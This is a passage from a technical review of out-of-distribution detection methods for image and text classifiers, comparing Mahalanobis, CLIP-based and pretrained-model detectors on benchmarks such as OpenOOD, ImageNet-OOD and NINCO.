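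Other errors came from features that helped detect some outliers but were irrelevant to others. This is why the best principal components for one outlier set could make other outliers harder to detect. For the transformers, choosing the right components closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

The best choice of features depends on how the outliers differ from the ID data. Suppose one kind of outlier differs only in feature 1 and another only in feature 2. A detector that keeps only feature 1 removes irrelevant variation for the first kind but can't detect the second at all. A detector that keeps both features includes some noise in each case. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are meant to reduce such noise using ID data alone, but on the transformers they brought little or no improvement over the original Mahalanobis distance.

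### What label uncertainty measures

A classifier can be uncertain about the label of an ordinary image. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes, such as a desk with both a keyboard and a mouse. A good classifier may divide its probability between the two labels, which lowers MSP even though nothing in the picture is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find the images with several correct labels. With these images as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD as the outliers, AUROC was only about 60%.

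A classifier can also make the opposite error and be confident about an outlier. In one experiment, LeNet-5, a small convolutional network trained to separate cars from trucks, labelled many images of dogs as trucks. Its confidence on these images had almost the same distribution as on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two groups.

Larger networks made similar mistakes. Across 14 networks and three outlier sets for ImageNet, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. Logit scores were close to chance on the "striped" pictures from Textures. This example is less convincing than the one with dogs, because Bitterwolf and colleagues had found a zebra, which is an ImageNet class, among the striped pictures.

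Li and colleagues found the same problem in text. They used BART, a language model, trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. BART was 96.3% accurate on this task. The outliers came from SNLI, which is built from image captions, and QNLI, which is built from questions about Wikipedia articles. The table shows FPR95.

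| Outliers | MSP | Largest logit | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 95.6% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| QNLI | 82.6% | 88.4% | 82.7% | 88.3% |

A detector that ignored its input would have an FPR95 of 95%, so the scores were useless on SNLI at this threshold. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so if BART still classifies its sentences correctly, a user may want the detector to accept them. QNLI is the stronger example because its task is different. Its task is to determine whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

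### More information about the model's uncertainty

A common reply is that detectors use the wrong kind of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to settle the model's parameters $\Theta$, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. With $\mathcal{H}$ for entropy and $\mathcal{I}$ for mutual information,

$$\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}_\Theta[p(y\mid x,\Theta)]\big)=\mathbb{E}_\Theta\big[\mathcal{H}(p(y\mid x,\Theta))\big]+\mathcal{I}(Y;\Theta)$$

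The left side is the total uncertainty about the label, and the last term is the epistemic part. Suppose two sets of parameters are equally plausible. If one assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two classes and the other assigns 0.1 and 0.9, the total is 0.693 nats, of which 0.368 is epistemic. If both assign 0.5 and 0.5, the total is the same but the epistemic part is zero. The keyboard and mouse should produce the second pattern, so an epistemic score wouldn't flag them.

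Li and colleagues reply that more in-distribution data reduces epistemic uncertainty, but outliers remain just as possible. They trained a Bayesian last layer on fixed ResNet-18 features to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, outlier detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary classifier.

The experiment is a good reason to be cautious about Bayesian last layers. It is weaker evidence against epistemic uncertainty in general, because a linear layer has few parameters and its training images constrain its output even on inputs far from them. A more flexible model can stay uncertain where it has no data, although nothing guarantees that deep networks do so in the right places.

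Combining the two families of scores didn't reliably help either. Li and colleagues summed normalised MSP and Mahalanobis scores, which improved detection of textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. A dog whose features match a cat's will also get similar logits, so both scores miss it.

### Is the oracle a fair standard?

The oracle is trained on the same kind of outliers it is tested on. Shafaei and colleagues' control network in OD-test had the same advantage, but lost most of it on a third dataset. Some of the oracle's lead may also come from cues specific to one outlier set, such as the source of its photographs. A detector trained without those outliers shouldn't be expected to match the oracle.

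The oracle's error isn't a strict lower limit either, because the oracle is linear and can only divide the feature space with a flat boundary. If outliers surrounded the ID data on every side, the oracle couldn't separate the two, but a distance score would detect the outliers easily.

An imperfect proxy can also be useful. MSP measures uncertainty about the label, yet it scored almost 80% on ImageNet-OOD in Yang and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues' examples show that the relationship between label uncertainty and being OOD can disappear completely, and that ID data alone may not reveal when it will. But the examples don't show that the relationship is usually too weak to be worth using.

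A more recent audit, *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), found a similar gap between a supervised classifier and detectors fitted to ID data, and one failure caused by a benchmark error. It examined a detector that switches off parts of a transformer and measures how the model's features change. On a set of business documents with memos as the outliers, the detector's AUROC was 32.6%, but a linear classifier trained with the labels separated the memos perfectly.

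The memos were one of the model's training classes, and the data used to fit the detector still included them, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the detector's AUROC was 91.1%, compared with 98.5% for the supervised classifier. On the three other document classes Balachandran held out in turn, the detector scored 8 to 14 points below the classifier. Across 19 settings without the error, the supervised classifier scored between 87% and 100%, and no detector fitted to ID data matched it.

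Balachandran used the error to design a test for other benchmarks. The test flags a benchmark when a supervised classifier separates the outliers almost perfectly but the best ID-only detector stays below 65%. It caught 18 of 20 deliberate errors and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean settings. Among 24 standard pairs, it flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, a result Balachandran attributes to real difficulty. This kind of leak therefore seems unlikely to explain the weak results on standard pairs.

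### Choosing a detector without outliers

If the best detector depends on how a classifier arranges its features, measuring that arrangement might help someone choose a detector. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on networks trained on four datasets of small images. On VGG-13, a convolutional network, energy and the largest logit did best on near shifts, and scores based on feature geometry became more competitive on farther ones. On fine-tuned vision transformers, most of the leading scores measured how badly the main feature directions reconstruct an image's features.

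They then tried to predict good detectors from eight measurements of neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to gather tightly around a mean that lines up with the classifier's weights. The measurements use only training data. After fitting the predictor on VGG-13 networks, they used it to produce a shortlist of detectors for each ResNet-18.

Each predicted shortlist was scored by how far its best detector fell short of the best of all 22 on a measure of undetected failures. The shortfall was 0.93 on near shifts and 0.50 on far ones, compared with 2.08 and 2.57 for the best single detector used everywhere. This comparison favours the shortlists, because each contained about eight detectors and a user couldn't find the best of them without outliers. Random shortlists of the same size had shortfalls of 1.46 and 1.43, so the measurements did help, but by less than the comparison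 with a single detector suggests. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well as the predicted ones.

A narrower choice, how strongly to rescale the lengths of feature vectors, has had more success on transformers. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) varies this rescaling in the Mahalanobis detector. The best setting differed between networks and outlier sets, which fits the claim that ID data can't identify the ideal distance. Even so, a setting chosen from the geometry of ID features alone had lower error than either no rescaling or full rescaling on every outlier set.

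### Specifying the outliers of concern

Tajwar and colleagues concluded that out-of-distribution detection is too broad a task, and Yang and colleagues call it "notoriously ill-defined". One remedy is to specify which outliers matter and collect examples of them. Tajwar and colleagues tried this by choosing the best settings for ODIN and Mahalanobis on each pair. With a tenth of the training data, ODIN then beat MSP on all 16 pairs, and its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 55.5% to 93.5%.

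Tuning a detector to a particular pair of datasets inflated the early results, but it is legitimate if the same kind of outlier will turn up in use. A food factory, for example, may know which foreign objects tend to fall onto its conveyor belt. The results are still optimistic, because the researchers reported the best of 44 settings for ODIN on each pair. Even with tuning, the better detector on some pairs depended on the amount of training data. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 11 pairs with all the training data and on six with a tenth of it.

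Li and colleagues suggest adding an "anything else" class when suitable examples exist, but they doubt this can work for self-driving cars, where each new outlier may be different. They also recommend deciding first whether a system should detect a change or cope with it. For example, a classifier that reads handwritten digits should ideally keep working on typed ones.

### Flagging only shifts that affect the task

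Another way to narrow the question is to ignore changes that don't affect the model's output. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, combine a trained model $f$ with an estimate of the ID density $p$, which they get from a diffusion model. Their score is based on

$$\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

where the sum runs over the input values $x_i$. This quantity averages zero over the ID distribution. Over a new distribution $q$, its average is

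$$-\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\left(\frac{\partial \log q}{\partial x_i}-\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial x_i}\right)\right]$$

The gradient of $f$, the vector of its first derivatives, points in the direction of fastest change in the output, so a shift at right angles to it doesn't change the output to first order.

Suppose the ID data follow a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and the model is $f(x)=x_2-x_1$. The second derivatives of $f$ are zero and the derivative of $\log p$ along $x_i$ is $-x_i$, so the first formula gives $x_1-x_2$. Moving the data 10 units along (1, 1) puts their centre at (7.07, 7.07) and leaves the average of $x_1-x_2$ at zero. Moving them 10 units along (1, −1) puts their centre at (7.07, −7.07) and raises that average to 14.1. Log-likelihood falls by 50 nats on average in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two shifts.

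Kozyra and Reinert trained a small network on this task. Its error was largest in the directions where the TASTE score was highest, because the network extrapolated badly there. On MNIST, moving the digits around the frame barely changed accuracy or the score, while rotating them lowered accuracy and raised the score.

But TASTE measures whether a shift interacts with the output, and such an interaction isn't always harmful. In the calculation above, $f$ solves the task exactly, so it makes no errors after either move, yet the score rises to 14.1 for one of them.

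The table gives AUROC on standard outlier sets and adversarial attacks. The ImageNet figures for TASTE come from a version that combines the responses of many classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, attacks | CIFAR-10, outliers | ImageNet, attacks | ImageNet, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 35.8% | 80.3% | 25.4% | 86.6% |
| Energy | 35.5% | 85.2% | 22.4% | 89.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.2% | 81.9% | 67.9% | 92.6% |
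| ViM | 55.0% | 81.7% | 37.6% | 94.3% |
| TASTE | 61.4% | 76.5% | 77.4% | 84.9% |

TASTE had the best overall average on both datasets, mainly because of its scores on the attacks. On the standard outliers, it scored below MSP. The overall ImageNet average gives attacks twice the weight of outliers, and with equal weights TASTE's lead over Mahalanobis shrinks from 3.8 points to 0.9. Narrowing the question hasn't produced a detector that is best in every case, though a score tied to the model's sensitivity seems to help with attacks.

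### Detecting harm directly

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines harm as an excessive rise in a deployed model's expected loss. Correct labels are needed to measure loss directly, but they may arrive late or not at all.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tried to detect harmful shifts without labels for the new data. They studied models that make predictions from tables of data, and tested batches of 128 cases instead of single inputs. Their monitor, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a small set of labelled ID examples. These goals conflict when the batch resembles the ID data. If the model can easily meet both, the batch is probably unlike the ID data, and CALD raises an alarm.

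They tested it on 14 shifts and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. Averaging their results over the seven harmful and seven benign shifts gives the following:

| Monitor | Alarm on harmful shifts | No alarm on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 95% | 45% |
| Nearest neighbours | 86% | 14% |
| Mahalanobis | 64% | 13% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 65% | 61% |
| CALD, better model | 95% | 57% |

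The nearest-neighbour monitor caught most harmful shifts but also raised alarms on nearly all other shifts. CALD did better, although its advantage over MSP came entirely from one benign shift, in a dataset of adult incomes where the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 points. MSP always raised an alarm there and CALD never did. On the other six benign shifts, MSP raised no alarm 52% of the time and CALD 50%. Nguyen and colleagues chose CALD's learning rate for each dataset using known outliers, though they report similar average results with a fixed rate.

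A monitor based only on features provably cannot track harm perfectly. Suppose a hospital's model makes mistakes only on patients over 80. An influx of 30-year-olds changes the features a great deal and raises accuracy, while a modest increase in patients over 80 lowers it. The monitor can detect that the patients have changed, but the hospital has to check some of the model's predictions against the correct diagnoses to know which change is harmful.

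## What more accurate and pretrained models change

Most of the detectors described so far score images in a new way but use an existing classifier. Replacing the classifier can change detection results as much as replacing the scoring method, and on some near shifts it has changed them much more.

### Accuracy on known classes

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, measured how closely outlier detection follows classification accuracy. They trained a small convolutional network on six classes of MNIST, SVHN or CIFAR-10 and used the other four as outliers. They also trained it on four CIFAR-10 classes, with 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, and on 20 TinyImageNet classes, with the other 180 as outliers. Across these tests and three training methods, accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with AUROC for detecting outliers.

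Some of that correlation comes from differences between the datasets. Digits are easy to classify and unknown digits are easy to detect, while both tasks are hard on TinyImageNet. Pooling the two datasets would therefore produce a correlation even if accuracy had no effect on detection within either one.

Vaze and colleagues avoided this problem in a larger test by keeping ImageNet as the ID data and changing the network. They drew the outliers from the larger ImageNet collection, in two sets of 1,000 classes, one close to the known classes in the WordNet hierarchy and one far from them. OpenOOD's SSB-hard comes from the close set. Across several kinds of network, the correlation between accuracy on the known classes and outlier detection performance was 0.88 on the close set and 0.63 on the far one. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 on both.

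Vaze and colleagues base their explanation on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, it correctly classifies 70% of the images to which it gives a top probability of 0.7. With unlimited data, the usual training loss produces a calibrated classifier, so they expect networks with lower test error to be better calibrated. They then expect low confidence from these networks to be a better sign of a new class. This last step is the weak one, because calibration concerns only the known classes and doesn't limit a network's confidence about new ones.

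They then tried to improve MSP just by training the classifier better. They trained for longer, altered the training images more strongly and used label smoothing, which trains the network to have slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. They compared the result with ARPL+CS, a leading method that trains on artificial "confusing" examples. The table gives AUROC.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, 6 classes against 4 | CIFAR-10 against 50 CIFAR-100 classes | TinyImageNet |
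|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, as published in 2018 | 67.7% | 80.5% | 57.7% |
| MSP, better training | 90.1% | 94.0% | 82.7% |
| Largest logit, better training | 93.6% | 96.5% | 83.0% |
| ARPL+CS, original training | 91.0% | 95.1% | 78.2% |
| ARPL+CS, better training | 93.9% | 96.7% | 82.5% |

On TinyImageNet, ARPL+CS had a published lead of 20.5 points over MSP, but when both were trained better, MSP was 0.2 points ahead. Over all six benchmarks, scoring by the largest logit and the retrained ARPL+CS differed by 0.03 points on average. Much of the apparent progress in open-set recognition had come from comparing new methods with a poorly trained baseline.

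### Where accuracy stops predicting detection

OpenOOD's more accurate transformers did not detect outliers better than its ResNet-50, although Zhang and colleagues had expected them to because of the correlation between accuracy and outlier detection.

The benefit of higher accuracy also depends on the detection score. On ImageNet-200, a training method called RegMixup raised accuracy from 86.4% to 87.3%. Near-shift AUROC rose from 83.3% to 84.1% with MSP, but fell from 82.4% to 79.4% with ASH.

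Li and colleagues plotted accuracy against MSP's AUROC for 54 ImageNet networks of nine types, with ImageNet-OOD as the outliers. The relationship was nearly linear up to about 75% accuracy. Above that, equally accurate networks differed much more in how well they detected outliers, and the pretraining data had a large effect.

### Pretraining on a larger collection

A pretrained network first learns from a large, broad dataset. Researchers then fine-tune it by training it further on the smaller dataset they care about. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied this method to CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where the best published AUROC had been about 85%.

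The networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the larger ImageNet collection, and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. BiT networks are ResNets, ViT is a vision transformer, and MLP-Mixer processes image patches with fully connected layers.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| BiT, wide ResNet-101 | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
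| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| ViT | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| ViT combined with a ResNet-50 | 91.7% | 92.1% | 96.2% |

On this pair, changing the network mattered more than changing the score. Moving from the ResNet-50 to the ViT raised MSP's AUROC by 10.7 points, while switching from MSP to Mahalanobis on the ViT added 3.6. Accuracy can't explain the whole difference between networks, because the wide ResNet-101 was slightly more accurate than the ViT but had an AUROC 8 points lower with MSP. Pretraining data can't explain it either, since all five networks were pretrained on the same collection.

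Fort and colleagues also tried the task themselves, sorting random pictures by whether they belonged to a CIFAR-10 class. They estimated their own AUROC at 96%, about the same as the best network. They don't claim this is the best a person could do.

Showing the network a few outliers improved detection further. With one labelled picture of each CIFAR-10 class, AUROC reached 98.7%, and with ten of each it reached 99.5%. This helps a team that has already met a new kind of object and wants to catch it next time, but these scores don't measure how well the detector would have caught the first one.

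### Scoring a picture against words

CLIP matches images with text. It has one network that turns an image into a vector $h$ and another that turns text into a vector $t$. CLIP's developers trained the two networks on 400 million captioned images from the internet, so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones.

This makes it possible to classify images without training on any of them. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP compares the image with each text by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A softmax turns the cosines into probabilities:

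$$p(i\mid x)=\frac{e^{\cos(h,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(h,t_j)/\tau}}$$

The simplest detector, MCM, uses the largest of these probabilities, so it is MSP with class names in place of a trained output layer. The known names still have to share all the probability, and adding names of things outside the class list gives it somewhere else to go. The score is then the share that goes to the known names:

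$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{known}}e^{\cos(h,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i\in\text{known}}e^{\cos(h,t_i)/\tau}+\sum_{j\in\text{other}}e^{\cos(h,t_j)/\tau}}$$

Suppose the known classes are "cat" and "dog", and a picture of a hamster has cosines of 0.24 and 0.26 with them. With $\tau=0.01$, the top probability is 0.88, so MCM might well accept the hamster as a dog. If the other names include "rodent", with a cosine of 0.29, the known names get only about 0.05 of the probability. For a picture of a dog with cosines of 0.23, 0.30 and 0.22 with "cat", "dog" and "rodent", the known names still get more than 0.999.

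Fort and colleagues gave the detector the names of the outlier classes. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, adding the CIFAR-10 class names to the CIFAR-100 names raised AUROC from 69.5% to 94.7%. With SVHN as the outliers, adding the single word "number" raised it from 93.1% to 99.7%. The researchers call this a weak form of outlier exposure, since the user needs no pictures of the outliers but does need to know what they are.

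A later method, NegLabel, removes that requirement by searching a large vocabulary such as WordNet for words unlike the known class names. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, point out that this search compares text with text, while CLIP learned to compare text with images. For example, the selected word "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, can score higher than "triceratops" for a picture of a triceratops. Choosing words far from the known names may also exclude the words that would help most on near shifts.

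### Results on OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP with an ordinary ImageNet classifier and with DINOv2, which was pretrained on a very large set of unlabeled images. All three were vision transformers of the same size. CLIP used only class names, while DINOv2 had a linear classifier trained on its features with ImageNet's labels. CLIP was much better than the ordinary classifier on far shifts, but the results on near shifts were mixed. DINOv2 was clearly better on both, and also when altered images of known classes counted as ID.

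Xu and colleagues' detector, InterNeg, chooses its words by comparing them with images. For each class, it averages the CLIP vectors of 16 training images and measures the distance from that average to the class's name. It keeps only words that are farther from every class's average than that class's name is, then picks the 2,000 that exceed those distances by the most in total.

InterNeg also learns while it is in use. When an image scores very low, InterNeg searches for artificial text whose vector matches the image, and adds that text to the list of other names if it passes the same distance test. The table gives AUROC with ImageNet as ID data. AdaNeg is an earlier method that also adapts to the test images.

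| Detector | Near shift | Far shift |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 60.1% | 84.8% |
| NegLabel | 75.2% | 94.9% |
| AdaNeg | 76.7% | 96.4% |
| InterNeg | 82.2% | 96.7% |
| ASH on a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix | 82.2% | 96.1% |

The last row comes from Zhang and colleagues. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, with good augmentation and a suitable score, did about as well as InterNeg, the CLIP-based detector. Pretraining on CLIP's 400 million captioned images has so far helped less on this benchmark than one might expect, although InterNeg didn't train on ImageNet and used only 16 images per class.

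The results for individual outlier sets show that the gap between near and far shifts has survived:

| ID data | Outliers | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | SSB-hard | 80.2% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | NINCO | 84.2% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet | Textures | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist | 99.7% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 99.4% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | 99.97% | 0.01% |

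InterNeg's 80.2% on SSB-hard is about as high as a perfect detector would be expected to score, given how many of that set's pictures contain known objects. NINCO is a better guide because its designers checked every picture. On NINCO, InterNeg still accepted three in five unknown objects at the usual threshold. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, it scored 12 points below the best transformer that Fort and colleagues fine-tuned five years earlier, so training on the ID data apparently still helps a great deal on that pair.

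Most of InterNeg's improvement over NegLabel came from adapting to the test images. Choosing better words raised the average AUROC across four outlier sets for ImageNet from 94.2% to 94.6%, and adding text derived from test images raised it to 97.4%. This kind of learning has an advantage on benchmarks because they supply thousands of outliers from one source. In use, it would help with an unfamiliar object that keeps turning up, but not the first time the object appears. Xu and colleagues found that InterNeg still beat AdaNeg when only one image in a thousand was an outlier, though that test contained just ten outliers.

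The vocabulary also matters, since replacing WordNet with another word list, Common-20K, raised the average FPR95 from 14.0% to 28.8%. Some settings were chosen using results on the test benchmarks, but performance changed little over a wide range of values.

### Outliers the model has already seen

A pretrained network can have learned about classes that are missing from its classifier's list of labels. ImageNet-21k contains many pictures of dogs, trucks and other CIFAR-10 classes, so Fort and colleagues' networks had learned about the outliers during pretraining, before they were fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. This probably makes detection much easier, because a network that has already learned to classify dogs is likely to give them distinct features.

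Vaze and colleagues found that a vision transformer detected outliers better than its accuracy predicted, but they noted that it had been pretrained on the supposedly unseen classes. Similarly, among Li and colleagues' 54 networks, those pretrained on ImageNet-21k had a much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD but almost the same ImageNet accuracy as the others. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21k, so these networks may have been trained on the test images themselves.

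OpenOOD forbids overlap between the images used for outlier exposure and the OOD test images. But Zhang and colleagues exempt CLIP and DINOv2 from the usual requirement that models train only on ID images. Applying that requirement to them would be hard, because nobody has a complete list of what, for example, CLIP's 400 million captioned training images show.

An experiment by Fort and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much labels in the pretraining data contribute. They compared a ViT pretrained without labels to one pretrained with labels, and stopped fine-tuning the latter early so that both reached about 89% accuracy on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as outliers, MSP scored 81.3% without labels and 88.8% with them, while Mahalanobis scored 88.8% and 93.1%. The model pretrained with labels therefore scored 4 to 8 points higher at equal accuracy. Some of that gain may come from better features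 in general, so it doesn't directly measure the benefit of having seen the outlier classes.

One reply is that people who run real systems want them to recognise as much of the world as possible. If a driving system has no label for camels but its network was pretrained on thousands of images of them, a warning based on that training is as useful as any other. Li and colleagues criticise the field but agree that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection.

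This is a good argument for using pretrained models, but the benchmark score then mostly estimates how well the system rejects objects that are familiar from pretraining and not on its list of classes. Suppose 95% of unexpected objects are familiar, and the detector catches 90% of those but only 40% of the rest. It catches 87.5% overall and would score 90% on a benchmark made of familiar objects. Neither figure shows the 40% rate, which matters most if the main worry is a hazard that nobody had thought of.

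Researchers can measure that last figure only if they keep the outlier classes out of pretraining. Vaze and colleagues tried to do this in a test on bird species. ImageNet contains some of the same species, so they pretrained without labels on Places, a dataset of scenes. A classifier of 100 species then had an AUROC of 88.3% on the easier unknown species and 79.3% on those that shared more visible traits with known ones.

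The bacterial DNA test is even cleaner because it splits classes by date of discovery. Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer to fill in missing letters in DNA sequences, using the training data and unlabelled validation data, which included bacteria discovered up to 2016. The test outliers were classes discovered later. Mahalanobis reached 77.5% with this model, up from 64.8% with a convolutional network that had no pretraining, and MSP reached 73.5%, up from 65.8%. The architecture changed as well, so pretraining may not explain the whole improvement. But a model can evidently get better at detecting classes absent from its pretraining data, even if 77.5% is far below the 96% reached on CIFAR images.

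### How much error remains in the largest models

Li and colleagues tested whether scale alone would solve the problem, using 12 networks ranging from a ResNet-18 to ViT-G/14, the largest DINOv2 model. Larger models did better. With MSP, a ResNet-50 accepted 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD images at the usual threshold, a large CLIP model 68.6% and ViT-G/14 56.2%. Using the largest logit instead of MSP lowered ViT-G/14's figure to 44.8%.

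Li and colleagues then trained their linear oracle on each network's features, using both ID images and outliers. Even with ViT-G/14, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below 100%. They conclude that no feature-based score could remove this error, and that scaling reduces it extremely slowly. The first claim is too strong, because a linear oracle's error isn't a strict lower limit for all feature-based scores.

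The error that the oracle avoids may matter more in practice. For every network, the oracle did better than the best of six ordinary scores, which included MSP, energy and both Mahalanobis distances, and the gap remained large as the networks grew. Using the outliers to choose the Mahalanobis features again closed much of that gap, so even the largest networks contain information about new classes that detectors built without outliers don't use.
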